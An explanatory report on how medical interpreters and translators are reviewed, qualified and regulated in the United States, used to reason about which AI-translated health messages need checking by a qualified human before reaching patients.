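# Medical Interpreting and Translation Practice as a Model for Human Checking of AI-Written Messages

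## How messages cross a language barrier in health care, and who can see an error

Medical interpreters and translators carry messages between patients and health workers who do not share a language. Interpreters work with speech or signing, and translators work with written text. In the United States, they serve a population of more than 25 million people who speak English less than "very well". The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Language Access for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026) reports 27.6 million such residents aged five and older in 2023, or 8.7% of that age group. The Migration Policy Institute's *Frequently Requested Statistics on Immigrants and Immigration in the United States* puts the number at 28.9 million for 2024. USAFacts' *How many people speak a language other than English at home* reports that 74.2 million people spoke another language at home in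 2025 and that 63.1% of them spoke English "very well", which leaves about 27 million who did not.

These figures come from the Census Bureau's yearly household survey. The group is defined broadly and includes people who speak English "well", who may manage a routine visit in English but not understand a surgical consent form. About 64% of the group speak Spanish. In a 2023 survey cited by the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, 30% of adults with limited English who had recently used health care reported trouble understanding a provider's instructions, and 27% reported trouble filling a prescription or understanding how to use it.

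Neither the patient nor the clinician can check what an interpreter or translator produces. The profession has rules for this situation, covering who may do the work, who reviews it, what to do about a mistake, and who is responsible for it. AI systems now write translations and many other consequential messages for readers who can't check them either. Which of the profession's practices would help a person check AI output before it reaches someone who can't check it?

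### Interpreting, translation and sight translation

*What's in a Word?* (Alvarado-Little, Ardemagni et al., 2010), a guide for two American professional associations, defines interpreting as understanding a spoken or signed message and expressing it faithfully in another language. Translation means converting a written text into a corresponding written text in another language. People confuse the two words in everyday English, and so do clinicians. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights quotes a resident physician who talks of "getting a translator" for a bedside conversation.

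The guide describes a sample working day for each job. Pilar, an interpreter, starts in the emergency department, where she interprets for a resident ordering X-rays after a car accident and for staff filling in insurance forms. Her later work includes a child's annual physical, reminder calls to patients, a pregnant woman with contractions, and a man about to have triple bypass surgery. In a psychiatric exam, she explains to the doctor that a 60-year-old Salvadoran refugee might not have heard of Amelia Earhart. She interprets in both directions, usually alone, and mostly in consecutive mode, in which the speaker stops after one or a few sentences so that she can interpret them. In simultaneous mode, which interpreters use in some emergencies and mental health visits, she would talk while listening, a few words behind the speaker. She relies on her memory, her notes and whatever she looked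 up beforehand. Other interpreters do the same job by telephone or video.

Nadya translates into Russian at a desk. Before writing anything, she reads all of a consent form for anesthesia. She looks up terms in medical dictionaries and the risks of anesthesia in medical books, then gives a draft to an editor, who has until the next day to review it. Most translators work only into their native language. Hospitals typically have them translate consent forms, instructions for procedures and discharge information.

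Sight translation mixes the two. The interpreter reads a document in one language and speaks its content in another, as Pilar does with the consent form for the bypass operation. Nadya reads a Russian consent form aloud to a patient who has forgotten his glasses, but this is not sight translation, because she translated the form the year before and someone had the chance to review it. Pilar produces her wording as she speaks, so no one can review it before her patient hears it.

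Interpreting, translation and sight translation differ in what they leave for a checker to review. Alvarado-Little and colleagues write that interpreting "is gone" once it has taken place, whereas people can store, review and revise a translation. Unless somebody records the conversation, any check on interpreting has to happen while the people are still talking. After a sight translation, the patient goes home with an English document and only a memory of the spoken translation.

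People with neither Pilar's training nor Nadya's do much of this work. An ad hoc interpreter is a relative, bystander or untested bilingual employee who interprets because nobody else is there. A bilingual nurse who has passed a language test, trained as an interpreter and interprets part-time is instead called a "dual-role" interpreter. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights heard of a Mandarin speaker who arrived for an ultrasound and got a handwritten note telling her to come back with a translator. She returned weeks later with her daughter.

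### Who can compare the two versions

When a doctor writes a discharge instruction in English and the patient receives it in Chinese, the doctor knows what she meant but cannot read the translation. The patient can read it but cannot check it against the English. Only someone who reads both languages can compare the two texts.

Even a bilingual reviewer cannot catch every error. If the doctor typed the wrong dose, a perfect translation will contain the wrong dose, and a reviewer who compares the texts will find that they match. The doctor is the one who could catch the mistake. A complete check therefore requires knowing both what the message should have said and what the translation means, and in most hospitals two different people have that knowledge.

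Clinicians do get hints that an interpreter has left something out. The National Council on Interpreting in Health Care's *Guide for Partnering with an Interpreter* advises those who feel this has happened to ask for the missing part. The obvious hint is a long answer from the patient followed by four words of English, but length is a poor guide. The same document warns that some medical concepts have no equivalent in the other language, so an accurate rendering may take much longer than the original.

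Pharmacies in the Bronx are a clearer example of a check that the checkers could not perform. Sharif and Tse (2010), in *Accuracy of computer-generated, Spanish-language medicine labels*, found at least one error in half of the labels they examined. According to Fox News' *Drug label accuracy getting lost in translation*, they surveyed 286 pharmacies, about three-quarters of which offered Spanish labels, nearly always produced by computer. They then produced 76 labels with 13 of the 14 programs the pharmacists named. Nearly all of the pharmacies said that a pharmacist checked the printouts, but most of those pharmacists were not fluent in Spanish. The programs are long out of date, so their error rate is no guide to current software, but a pharmacist who does not know Spanish still cannot check a Spanish label.

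*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (2023) reports an experiment that deliberately put physicians in this position. All of them were fluent in English and knew no Chinese. Each physician read a discharge instruction, then saw one sentence from it beside a Chinese machine translation and had to respond to that translation, at first without help.

### Kinds of error

The usual list of interpreting errors has five types. KFF Health News' *Trained Interpreters For Patients With Limited English Can Help Avoid Medical Mishaps* describes a study in which Glenn Flores and colleagues applied the list to recordings of 57 visits by Spanish-speaking families to two pediatric emergency departments in Massachusetts. An instruction a doctor might give can illustrate the differences between the types: "Take one tablet once a day with food, and call us if you feel dizzy."

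- Omission: the interpreter leaves out "with food".
- Addition: the interpreter puts in "in the morning", which the doctor did not say.
- Substitution: "once a day" becomes "twice a day".
- Added opinion (researchers often write "editorialization"): the interpreter contributes a view of their own, such as "dizziness is nothing to worry about".
- False fluency: the interpreter makes up a word that does not exist in the target language. The example in KFF Health News is "ear-o" for the Spanish *oreja*.

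False fluency can be easier for the patient to notice than for the doctor. A doctor who knows no Spanish may take "ear-o" for a Spanish word. The patient knows at once that it isn't one, but may not know which word the interpreter meant.

The first four also apply to written translation. The five labels don't indicate how much an error matters, so it helps to distinguish three properties. Adequacy is how much of the source meaning survives in the target. Fluency is how naturally the target reads. Clinical severity is what could happen to the patient as a result of an error. An error is clinically significant if it could change the diagnosis, the treatment or what the patient does.

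A constructed example separates them. The English source is "Take one tablet once a day with food." In Spanish, *once* is the number eleven.

| Spanish version | What a Spanish speaker understands | Adequacy | Fluency | Clinical severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tome una tableta once veces al día con comida. | Take one tablet eleven times a day with food. | One word wrong | Good | Possibly fatal |
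| Tomar un tableta uno vez al día con comida. | The right instruction, in bad grammar | Complete | Poor | None |
| Tome una tableta una vez al día. | Take one tablet once a day. | "With food" missing | Good | Depends on the drug |

The first row resembles real errors. Sharif and Tse document "once a day" turning into "eleven times per day", and they mention a case, reported by Fox News, of a man who took eleven pills of each of his two blood pressure drugs instead of one. A pharmacist who reads only English would recognize almost nothing in the row except "once", which matches the doctor's order, so the word most likely to reassure the pharmacist is the error.

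Someone who judged these sentences by their grammar would reject the harmless one and accept the other two. A bilingual reader with no medical background cannot judge how serious the error in the third row is, because omitting "with food" is trivial for some drugs and serious for others. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* therefore rates adequacy and clinical risk separately.

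### Why fluent output hides errors

A reader who has only the translation can judge its fluency but no other aspect of its quality. Such a reader might naturally treat fluency as a sign of accuracy, and there is some evidence that people do. In the pilot study *Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018), users of machine translation reacted more strongly to errors of fluency than of adequacy. The study was small, and its conclusion recommends larger studies with a better design, so it is some evidence of the direction of the effect but weak evidence of its size.

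The old pharmacy software sometimes made errors that patients could spot. Fox News lists "two kiss" for "two times" and "by the little" for "by mouth". A patient who reads "two kiss" on a pill bottle knows that something is wrong and can go back to the counter. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights recounts a 2021 error that was harder to notice. The Virginia Department of Health's English website told residents that the COVID-19 vaccine was "not required", and machine translation turned this into Spanish for "not necessary". The Spanish sentence was ordinary and plausible, so Spanish-speaking residents had no reason to doubt it, and officials who read only English had no reason to check it. Even a bilingual reader in a hurry might have missed the error, because the two phrases overlap in meaning. But "not required" is a statement about the law, while "not necessary" can pass for medical advice,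 and public health experts strongly recommended the vaccine at the time.

Better fluency therefore removes the one warning of an error that the patient could detect alone. Unless adequacy improves to match, the remaining errors can be found only by comparing the translation with the source.

### How machine translation and AI interpreting work, and where hospitals use them

The machine translation tools of the early 2000s used statistics to translate a sentence piece by piece, so their output was often disjointed. Current systems use a neural network that takes in whole sentences or documents and generates the translation one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each based on its probability given the source and the words already chosen. This favors natural sentences, but the basic procedure doesn't include comparing the finished sentence with the source. Large language models, the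 systems behind chatbots, translate in much the same way but also follow written instructions, so a clinician can ask for a translation and simpler wording in one step. This makes a checker's job harder, because a missing detail may be an error or part of the simplification.

Newer methods are more accurate, though accuracy still varies a good deal between languages. Their characteristic fault is "hallucination", or producing material that was not in the source, which is an addition or a substitution in the terms above. Bill Rivers, a language access consultant, told the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights in March 2025 that AI interpreting also produces hallucinations, along with random errors. The Commission adds that hallucination is rarer in AI translation than in software that transcribes speech.

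That comparison matters for AI interpreting because many systems transcribe the speech, translate the transcript, and then read the translation aloud in a synthetic voice. Other systems translate speech directly into speech. If the transcription is wrong, the translation can accurately render a sentence that nobody said. A bilingual reviewer would need the audio to catch the error, because the translation would match the transcript.

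The better-documented uses of machine translation in health care are informal. *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation* (2022), which draws on interviews with 20 American physicians, surgeons, nurses and midwives, describes clinicians who use it when they are short of time, when the stakes seem low, or when their hospital has few or no interpreters. Patients use it too. Zahra Rahimi, who came to the United States from Afghanistan as a teenager, told the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights that she used Google Translate to explain her family's symptoms to doctors, and that both sides were frustrated when the right words would not come. Researchers have also repeatedly tested machine translation on written discharge instructions. Federal rules require a qualified human translator to review machine translations of critical text. For everything else, a clinician who is already short of time decides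 whether the stakes are low enough to go without a check.

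## Deciding which messages need a human check

In American health care, the law makes part of this decision for the clinician. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform law, prohibits discrimination, including by national origin, in health programs that receive federal money. Failing to serve people who speak little English can count as discrimination by national origin. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces the section through regulations that bind hospitals, clinics, nursing homes, insurers and state Medicaid agencies, among others. One clause, 45 CFR 92.201(c)(3), covers machine translation.

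### The conditions for review

eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, the government's online text of the regulation, sets out the duty in one sentence. A provider that uses machine translation must have a qualified human translator review the result when at least one of these conditions holds:

- The text is critical to the rights, benefits or meaningful access of a person with limited English.
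- Accuracy is essential.
- The source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

A consent form for surgery meets all of the conditions. Less obvious messages often meet one. "Keep an eye on the wound" contains no medical vocabulary, but it is non-literal, and a word-for-word translation could confuse the reader. A wrong date in an appointment reminder can cause the patient to miss the visit. Read literally, the conditions cover nearly everything a clinician would write to a patient about care, and exclude little besides messages such as parking directions and cafeteria menus.

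The duty to review is the same for every target language and every translation tool. A Spanish translation from the best current model needs the same review as a Somali one from an old phone app, so the clause doesn't go out of date with each new model. But it doesn't help a hospital with 200 documents waiting and one translator on shift decide which to review first.

HHS explained its reasons in *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a December 5 letter to health organizations. HHS wrote that AI can make services more efficient but carries risks, and that providers must use it in ways that do not harm the rights of the people they serve. Human review is meant to ensure accuracy. HHS also noted that a patient may speak English but be unable to read it, that health care uses technical vocabulary, and that communication failures lead to worse health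 outcomes. These are good reasons to be careful with important text, but the letter contains no error rates, so we can't judge from it whether the conditions are too broad or too narrow.

The letter is looser than the regulation on one point. Under the letter, a translation needs no review if the text is not critical, accuracy is not essential, "or" the source has no complex language. Read literally, that "or" would exempt "Take one tablet once a day" because its language is simple. The regulation requires review of that sentence because accuracy is essential. Under the regulation, a translation is exempt only when all three statements are true. The regulation prevails here because a footnote in the letter states that the letter does not bind the public.

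### When the review has to happen

The clause does not specify whether the review must come before the patient gets the translation. HHS's letter says that waiting for a translator may not be feasible in an emergency, such as when an emergency medical technician has to treat someone urgently and no other language service is available. Machine translation may then be reasonable while someone finds a qualified interpreter, but a qualified translator must check the output afterwards, "as soon as practicable". This implies that the review ordinarily comes first. For translations that need no review, HHS wants providers to warn patients that the text may contain errors.

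The law firm McDermott Will & Emery's summary, *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*, applies "as soon as practicable" to the review of critical documents in general and leaves out the letter's emergency condition. A hospital that relied on the summary could hand out a discharge instruction on Monday and review it on Thursday, which HHS's letter allows only if waiting for the review was not feasible.

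Even the emergency allowance for machine translation has a thin legal basis, because it appears only in the letter, as a statement of how HHS understands its own rule. The regulation's own emergency exception covers only human interpreters. It lets an untrained adult, or even a child, interpret temporarily during an imminent threat to safety, provided that the qualified interpreter who arrives later confirms or supplements what they communicated.

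Sources also disagree about whether the clause covers speech. HHS's letter describes machine translation as text-based. Youdelman and de Kervor (2025), in the National Health Law Program's guide *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557*, read the clause as covering speech-based output too. The program is an advocacy organization, but their reading deserves some weight because de Kervor was the department's contact for Section 1557 questions in HHS's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2022), the proposed version of the rule. Still, the clause refers to "underlying text" and "source documents" and assigns the review to a translator, which fits writing better than conversation. Even under the narrower reading, AI interpreting would be regulated, because another part of the same regulation requires providers to offer a qualified interpreter whenever the rules require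 interpreting.

### Whether the clause is still in force

The clause was still in the regulation on July 20, 2026, after a court ruling and several federal policy changes that could have affected it.

On October 22, 2025, a federal court in Mississippi decided *Tennessee v. Kennedy* and struck down parts of the 2024 rule. The court held that HHS had exceeded its authority by extending the ban on sex discrimination to cover gender identity. A government notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists every provision the court voided, and 92.201 is not among them. When HHS announced the ruling on June 1, 2026, it said it would keep enforcing the rule's protections against national-origin discrimination, which are the ones that matter for language.

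On March 1, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14224, which made English the official language of the United States and revoked a 2000 order on access to federal services for people with limited English. The Department of Justice's *Notice of Rescission of Guidance to Federal Financial Assistance Recipients* (2025) then withdrew the department's advice on language access, effective March 21. *Designating English as the Official Language of the United States* (2025), an analysis by the health policy research organization KFF, concludes that hospitals' duties under Section 1557 stayed the same, because an executive order cannot override a statute or a regulation that went through formal rulemaking. Several states, including California and New York, also have their own language access laws.

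HHS has since withdrawn some of its older civil rights documents, but its *Rescission of Office for Civil Rights Documents under Executive Order 14192* (January 2026) does not list the December 2024 letter.

The change that comes closest to affecting the review clause is a rule that HHS announced on July 23, 2026. It ended "disparate-impact" liability under the department's regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, a separate law against discrimination by recipients of federal money. A policy has a disparate impact if it harms one group more than others, whether or not anyone intended that. Giving every patient the same English paperwork could clearly have this effect, so HHS gave up one way of acting against it. *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, from LeadingAge, an association of providers of services for older people, describes the change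 as limited to Title VI. The review clause is part of Section 1557, and the change does not affect it.

The Center for Reproductive Rights' *Trump administration releases the long overdue 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026) reports that the federal agenda of July 3 includes a plan for a new Section 1557 rule, whose text HHS had not yet published. The Center expects it to concern sex discrimination. For now, enforcement is a bigger worry than the wording. KFF expects the federal retreat on language access to leave providers unsure of their obligations and with fewer resources.

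### What AI translation gets wrong, by language

The clause applies equally to every language, but AI translates some languages better than others. In 2025, Melissa Martos and colleagues measured the difference by comparing AI and professional translations of 34 discharge instructions from Seattle Children's Hospital, divided into 148 sections, in Spanish, Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali. According to Public Health Post's *When AI Translations Fall Short*, professional interpreters scored the translations from 1 to 5 on how natural they sounded, how accurate they were, how well they kept the meaning and tone, and how much their errors would matter for the patient's care.

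On average, the professional translations scored higher than the AI translations on all four measures. Spanish was the exception, with no notable difference between the two. In the other three languages, the AI scored worse on accuracy and seriousness of errors as well as on style.

Martos and colleagues suggest that Spanish does better because its sentence structure is closer to that of English. They acknowledge that this is speculation, and it can't be the whole explanation, because Chinese and Vietnamese also normally use the same subject-verb-object order as English. Another likely cause is that models have been trained on far less text in some languages than in others, which fits the researchers' recommendation to train models on a wider range of languages. If training material is the main problem, newer models may have closed the gap for Vietnamese, while the gap for Somali, which has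 much less written material to train on, may have lasted longer.

Models have improved greatly since this study, so the size of the gaps it reported is a poor guide to current software. Its finding that quality depends on the language is probably a better guide. To learn how well its current model works for its own patients, a hospital has to test that model in the languages they read.

To decide what to check, a hospital needs to know how often serious errors occur, which an average score doesn't show. Suppose that ten translated sections score 4.6 on average for the seriousness of their errors. Six sections could be perfect and four have a trivial flaw, or nine could be perfect and one score 1, the worst possible mark. The first batch needs hardly any checking, while the second contains a translation that could injure somebody.

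### From sentence to document

Translation error rates often refer to single sentences, but patients act on whole documents. Even if only a small share of sentences contain errors, a large share of documents can contain at least one.

Let p be the chance that a sentence contains an error, and n the number of sentences. The chance that one sentence is correct is 1 − p. If errors occur independently, the chance that all n sentences are correct is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one error is whatever remains:

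1 − (1 − p)^n

The rates in this table are assumptions chosen to show how the formula behaves, and do not describe any particular model.

| Chance of an error per sentence | 5 sentences | 10 sentences | 20 sentences | 40 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 18.2% | 33.1% |
| 5% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% | 87.1% |

If software gets 99% of sentences right and its errors are independent of one another, nearly a fifth of its 20-sentence discharge instructions would contain at least one error.

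The formula assumes that errors are independent, but real errors probably aren't. If a model misinterprets an abbreviation on the first line, it may repeat the mistake throughout the document, and a hastily typed note gives it more chances to make errors than a tidy one. When errors cluster, the same number of errors falls on fewer documents, so the formula overstates the share of documents affected. In the extreme case, every sentence in a document is wrong or every sentence is right, and a 1% error rate per sentence means that only 1% of documents contain an error. With that rate and 20 sentences per document, the true share is therefore between 1% and 18%, depending on how much the errors cluster. A hospital would have to count errors by document as well as by sentence to find the true share.

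Most errors are also harmless. If one error in ten is clinically significant, a 1% error rate means a 0.1% rate of clinically significant errors, which would affect 2% of 20-sentence documents, according to the table. A hospital that sent out 10,000 of these documents a year without review would expect about 200 to contain a clinically significant error. Whether 200 is acceptable depends partly on how many documents with such errors the hospital's human translators would have produced, and few hospitals are likely to know that.

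The formula also works in reverse. To keep the chance of a clinically significant error in a 20-sentence document below 5%, the rate per sentence has to stay below about 0.26%, or one sentence in 390. By a standard statistical rule, a tester who finds no errors in N sentences can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/N. A hospital would therefore need to test about 1,170 sentences in each language and find no clinically significant errors. That is feasible for Spanish, but for a language in which the hospital discharges only five patients a year, collecting that many sentences from 20-sentence documents would take almost 12 years, so its staff will have to decide without a reliable estimate of the error rate.

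### A sorting procedure

A hospital has a legal reason to write down how it decides which messages need a human check. Under eCFR, when HHS judges whether a provider has met its duty, it must give substantial weight to the importance of the particular communication and consider the effectiveness of the provider's written language access procedures. The procedure below uses four properties of a message: document type, urgency, reversibility and language. For providers under Section 1557, the document type determines whether a translator must review the translation. The other properties help answer questions the clause leaves open, such as which document to review first and what to do when no translator is free.

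The regulation lists documents that must come with a notice offering free language help, but it doesn't list which types need review. The notice list, which Youdelman and de Kervor set out, includes consent forms, discharge papers, notices that deny or end benefits, medical bills, complaint forms and messages about public health emergencies. HHS wrote it for another purpose, but sending everything on it to a translator is a sensible default. Staff check any other message against the three conditions and send it to a translator if it meets at least one.

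Much of the text in such documents is the same for every patient. A translator can review the standard part once, and the hospital can reuse it for years, as with the Russian consent form that Nadya translated a year before her patient needed it. Only the sentences written for each patient then need a new review. If that cuts the unreviewed part of a discharge instruction from 40 sentences to 5, the chance that it contains an error before review falls from 33% to 5% at the 1% rate. The translator also has an eighth as much to read. Someone still has to check how the standard and new sentences fit together, because a correct standard sentence can become wrong when a clinician adds an exception below it.

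The next factor is urgency, which depends on when the patient will first act on the message. A patient who takes the first tablet tonight needs the instruction tonight, while a letter about a visit in three weeks can wait a day for a translator. Hospitals should not treat every discharge as an emergency. HHS's example involves urgent medical care with no other language service available, which is different from a ward simply being busy.

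If a message cannot wait, reviewing it later helps only if the effects of an error can still be prevented or reversed. Someone who finds a wrong appointment time the next morning can phone the patient. But nobody can undo an operation that a patient consented to because of a bad translation, and a drug overdose may cause harm before the translator opens the file. Late review also requires a way to give the patient the correction in their own language. Without a working phone number and an interpreter to make the call, the hospital only learns what went wrong.

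When two documents are equally urgent and equally hard to undo, the one in the language the model handles worse should go first in the review queue. An untested language should be treated as one of those the model handles worst. Under the clause, a Spanish discharge instruction must be reviewed even if the model has a good record in Spanish, though that record can justify reviewing it second. But the languages in which AI does worst are often those with the fewest translators, so the documents that most need a check may also wait longest for one.

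| Message | Why it needs review | If no translator is free |
|---|---|---|
| Directions to the parking garage | It does not | Send it, with a warning that it may contain errors |
| Reminder to fast before a blood test | Accuracy is essential | Use a standard text that a translator has already reviewed |
| Discharge instructions for a new drug | All three conditions hold | Have an interpreter explain them before the patient leaves, and send the reviewed translation afterwards |
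| Consent form for planned surgery | All three conditions hold, and nobody can undo the operation | Wait |
| A paramedic's typed question at an accident | Accuracy is essential, but so is speed | Use machine translation if nothing else is available, and have a translator check it as soon as possible |

The warning on the parking directions doesn't show patients which sentence is wrong, so it is more useful with a phone number to call. The warning itself should use wording that a translator has reviewed, since a mistranslated warning may not protect patients.

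### Delay and English-only documents

The main objection to mandatory review is that a rule meant to protect patients from a few bad sentences leaves many of them with instructions they can't read. A reviewed translation is better than an unreviewed one, but for a patient leaving the hospital in an hour, the choice may be between an unreviewed translation and none. If the translator needs until tomorrow, the patient goes home with instructions in English.

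Evidence suggests that patients often go without language help. In the survey KFF reports, 48% of adults with limited English had met at least one language barrier in health care in the previous three years. Filling out forms was a problem for 34%, and talking to office staff for 33%. They had these problems even though the law already entitled them to free language help. The survey did not measure how many had received English-only documents because a translation was waiting for review, so it shows that the need is large but not that review causes it.

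The strength of the objection depends on the document. Suppose that 30 of every 100 patients who receive English-only instructions fail to follow them properly, and that 2 of every 100 unreviewed translations contain a clinically significant error. The unreviewed translation is the better choice unless an average wrong instruction does more than 15 times as much harm as an average unread one. That seems unlikely for a page about changing a dressing. It is quite possible for the dose of a blood thinner, because patients know they need help with a page they can't read, while they will probably follow a wrong instruction that is fluent. If the model does worse in another language and makes clinically significant errors at a rate of 0.5% per sentence, about 9.5 of every 100 translations of 20 sentences contain one. A wrong instruction then only has to be about three times as harmful as an unread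 one for the English-only page to be the better choice. All of these rates are assumptions. A hospital could use its own rates to settle which option is safer for each kind of document, but the law would still require review.

The objection is weaker where a hospital has interpreters. An interpreter can go through the instructions by telephone before discharge, and the reviewed translation can follow the next day, so the patient doesn't have to choose between an unreviewed translation and a page of English. Going home without a readable page for one night is a real drawback, but a much smaller one than never getting a readable page. Reviewing standard texts in advance shortens the wait further. However, KFF warns that if federal agencies produce fewer translated materials, providers will have fewer ready-made consent documents and health education leaflets to use.

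The remaining case is a clinic with no interpreter for the language, no translator until next week, and a patient who is not in an emergency. Here the objection is right, and the rule works badly. The review clause applies only to providers that use machine translation, so a clinic plainly violates it by handing over an unreviewed translation of a discharge instruction, but not by handing over the English page. Giving the patient the English page may violate the more general duty to take "reasonable steps" to provide meaningful access, but that is harder to prove. A cautious administrator therefore has a reason to choose English, even when a translation with a warning and a phone number would serve the patient better.

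The regulation requires language services to be timely as well as accurate, so delay counts as a failure. Hospitals could count the documents that go out in English only, the hours that translations wait for review, and the errors that reviewers find. If English-only discharges increase after a hospital introduces review, some of its patients are worse off than before, and the hospital needs more translators or more reviewed standard texts.

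## Choosing a qualified person to do the check

The review clause requires a "qualified human translator". The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 92.4 Definitions* defines a qualified translator as someone who has demonstrated proficiency in writing and understanding both English and at least one other written language. The translator must be able to translate accurately and impartially in both directions, using any specialized vocabulary the text needs, without changing, omitting or adding anything. They must also follow the profession's ethical principles, including confidentiality.

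A qualified interpreter has to meet almost the same conditions as a qualified translator, but in speech rather than writing, so a person can qualify for one job and not the other. An interpreter with 20 years in the emergency department is not a qualified translator until she has shown that she can also write the language.

Neither definition mentions a certificate, a degree or a number of training hours, so hospitals have a lot of freedom in deciding who has "demonstrated" proficiency. Neither mentions reviewing, although the clause has the translator find errors in text that software wrote. The translator's definition covers only the ability to produce a translation. Many good translators are probably good at both, but someone can meet the definition without having shown that they can review.

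### Bilingual employees

The regulation has a separate category, "qualified bilingual staff," for employees who are assigned to speak to patients directly in another language and have shown their employer that they speak and understand both languages well enough. A nurse in this category can explain a wound dressing to a patient in Vietnamese. Her status covers only her own conversations, so it doesn't qualify her to interpret for the surgeon or review a Vietnamese discharge instruction.

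The Code of Federal Regulations bars hospitals from relying on unqualified staff to communicate with patients who have limited English. A receptionist who has only said that she speaks Vietnamese therefore can't do this work. HHS also states in its 2024 letter that describing oneself as proficient is not enough.

This caution is reasonable because people often misjudge their own ability. The American Translators Association (ATA) reports that about 80% of candidates fail its certification exam, and an article on its website attributes this partly to overconfidence. Some who failed could still spot a wrong dose, but a hospital can't tell which ones by asking them. Other people's estimates aren't reliable either. In an Australian study, *What is needed in culturally competent healthcare systems?*, interpreters reported that hospital staff and families often overestimated a relative's ability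 to interpret.

### What the certification exams test

Two American organizations certify medical interpreters. CCHI, the Certification Commission for Healthcare Interpreters, has a bilingual exam for Spanish, Arabic and Mandarin. Candidates first take a knowledge test, which CCHI describes as 100 multiple-choice questions in English, mostly about situations that arise on the job. In the bilingual exam, they listen to recorded conversations and interpret them aloud. According to CCHI, this exam is 75% consecutive interpreting, 14% simultaneous interpreting, 9% sight translation and 2% written translation.

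For the written part, candidates read an English passage and pick one of four translations. This is the part of the exam closest to a checker's work, since candidates compare a source with possible translations, but it adds almost nothing to the score. Candidates never write a sentence in the other language. If Pilar held this certificate in Spanish, it would be good evidence that she can interpret a conversation about bypass surgery, but almost no evidence that she can correct a Spanish consent form.

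For every other spoken language, CCHI uses an exam that runs from English to English. Candidates repeat sentences exactly, paraphrase them, and restate a passage without using its underlined medical terms. These tasks measure memory and comprehension, which any interpreter needs. The only task in the other language, describing a picture, doesn't count toward the score. CCHI requires separate proof of language proficiency before it grants the credential, but a Somali interpreter can pass the exam without an examiner hearing her interpret an English sentence into Somali. The credential is still stricter than the one it replaces, which required only the multiple-choice test. CCHI began phasing out the older credential in January 2025.

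The other organization is the National Board of Certification for Medical Interpreters (NBCMI). It offers an oral exam in Spanish, Cantonese, Mandarin, Russian, Korean and Vietnamese to candidates who have passed a written exam (*CMI Credential*). The oral exam has 12 consecutive interpreting scenarios and 2 sight translations, according to a commercial study guide (Chen, 2026). In all other languages, the written exam alone earns a credential called the Hub-CMI. NBCMI accepts a high school diploma from a country where the language is spoken as evidence that the candidate knows it (*Prerequisites for Hub-CMI all other Languages*).

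Candidates who pass a written exam often fail an oral one. NBCMI's *Annual Report 2024* shows that candidates passed 77% of the written exams that year but only 48% of the oral exams (260 of 539), even though everyone who took the oral exam had already passed the written one. These totals count exams, so they may include several attempts by the same person. No oral exam exists in Somali, but if Somali candidates are like the others, many Hub-CMI holders in Somali would fail one.

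Translators take a different kind of exam. The American Translators Association gives candidates three passages of 225 to 275 words and has them translate two, with dictionaries allowed. Under its *Grading Procedure*, two graders mark each passage, and a candidate fails if either grader gives 18 or more error points on either passage.

The American Translators Association (ATA) certificate covers one language pair in one direction, although the legal definition requires both. The ATA notes that translating out of one's native language accounts for a high percentage of failures on its practice test. A reviewer of discharge instructions has to judge text in the patient's language, so a certificate for translating from Spanish into English is the wrong one when the patient speaks Spanish. The exam also avoids highly specialized terminology, so a certified translator may not know any medicine.

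The international standard for healthcare interpreting, ISO 21998, doesn't help in choosing a reviewer of written messages because it concerns spoken and signed communication. It was published in 2020 and sets requirements and recommendations for interpreters and the companies that supply them. The definitions in the American regulation don't refer to it.

### Evidence that qualification matters

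The best evidence comes from recordings of real visits. Researchers transcribe the conversation, mark each place where the interpreter's version differs from the original, and judge whether the difference could have affected the patient's care.

Glenn Flores and colleagues published one such study in 2003, which found about 31 errors per visit in 13 pediatric visits. Their 2012 study of 57 emergency visits, described earlier, found 1,884 errors, or 33 per visit, according to KFF Health News. In *Inaccurate Language Interpretation and Its Clinical Significance*, Nápoles, Santoyo-Olsson and colleagues (2015) found an average of 27 errors per visit in 32 adult visits to a public hospital clinic in California. The table gives the share of errors that each team judged potentially consequential. The 2012 shares also appear in *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes*,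 a 2023 review.

| Study | Professional interpreters | Ad hoc interpreters | No interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flores and colleagues, 2003 | 53% (hospital interpreters) | 77% | Not reported here |
| Flores and colleagues, 2012 | 12% | 22% | 20% |
| Nápoles and colleagues, 2015 | 3% in person, 7% by video | 8% | Not studied |

Ad hoc interpreters did worst in every study, but the percentages vary widely between studies. Better training alone can't explain why the figure for professional interpreters fell from 53% to 12% in nine years, because the ad hoc figure fell just as steeply. The studies probably used different thresholds for "potentially consequential", so comparisons within a row are more useful than comparisons between rows.

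In the 2012 study, ad hoc interpreters were no better than having no interpreter. False fluency, or inventing words, made up 32% of their errors, compared with 14% for professionals.

The most useful finding in the 2012 study for choosing a checker is that professionals with more training made fewer errors, and a smaller share of their errors were potentially consequential. Those with at least 100 hours of training made a median of 12 errors per visit, of which 2% were potentially consequential. Those with less training made a median of 33, of which 12% were potentially consequential. Multiplying these figures gives roughly one potentially consequential error every four visits for the first group and four in every visit for the second. Years of experience made no significant difference, so a hospital that selects interpreters by experience may be using the wrong criterion.

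However, only 20 of the 57 visits had a professional interpreter, and the training result comes from splitting those into two groups. Interpreters who complete 100 hours of training may also have been better to begin with. The result is a good reason to ask about training, but it doesn't establish 100 hours as a threshold.

Nápoles and colleagues divided interpreted conversations into stretches of continuous speech and found an error in 54% of those handled by ad hoc interpreters, compared with 25% for professionals in the room and 23% for professionals on video. The professionals had taken a 40-hour course and passed a test in both languages. The ad hoc interpreters were a nurse and four adult children of patients. In 16% of their stretches, they answered a question themselves instead of interpreting it, compared with 1% for the professionals.

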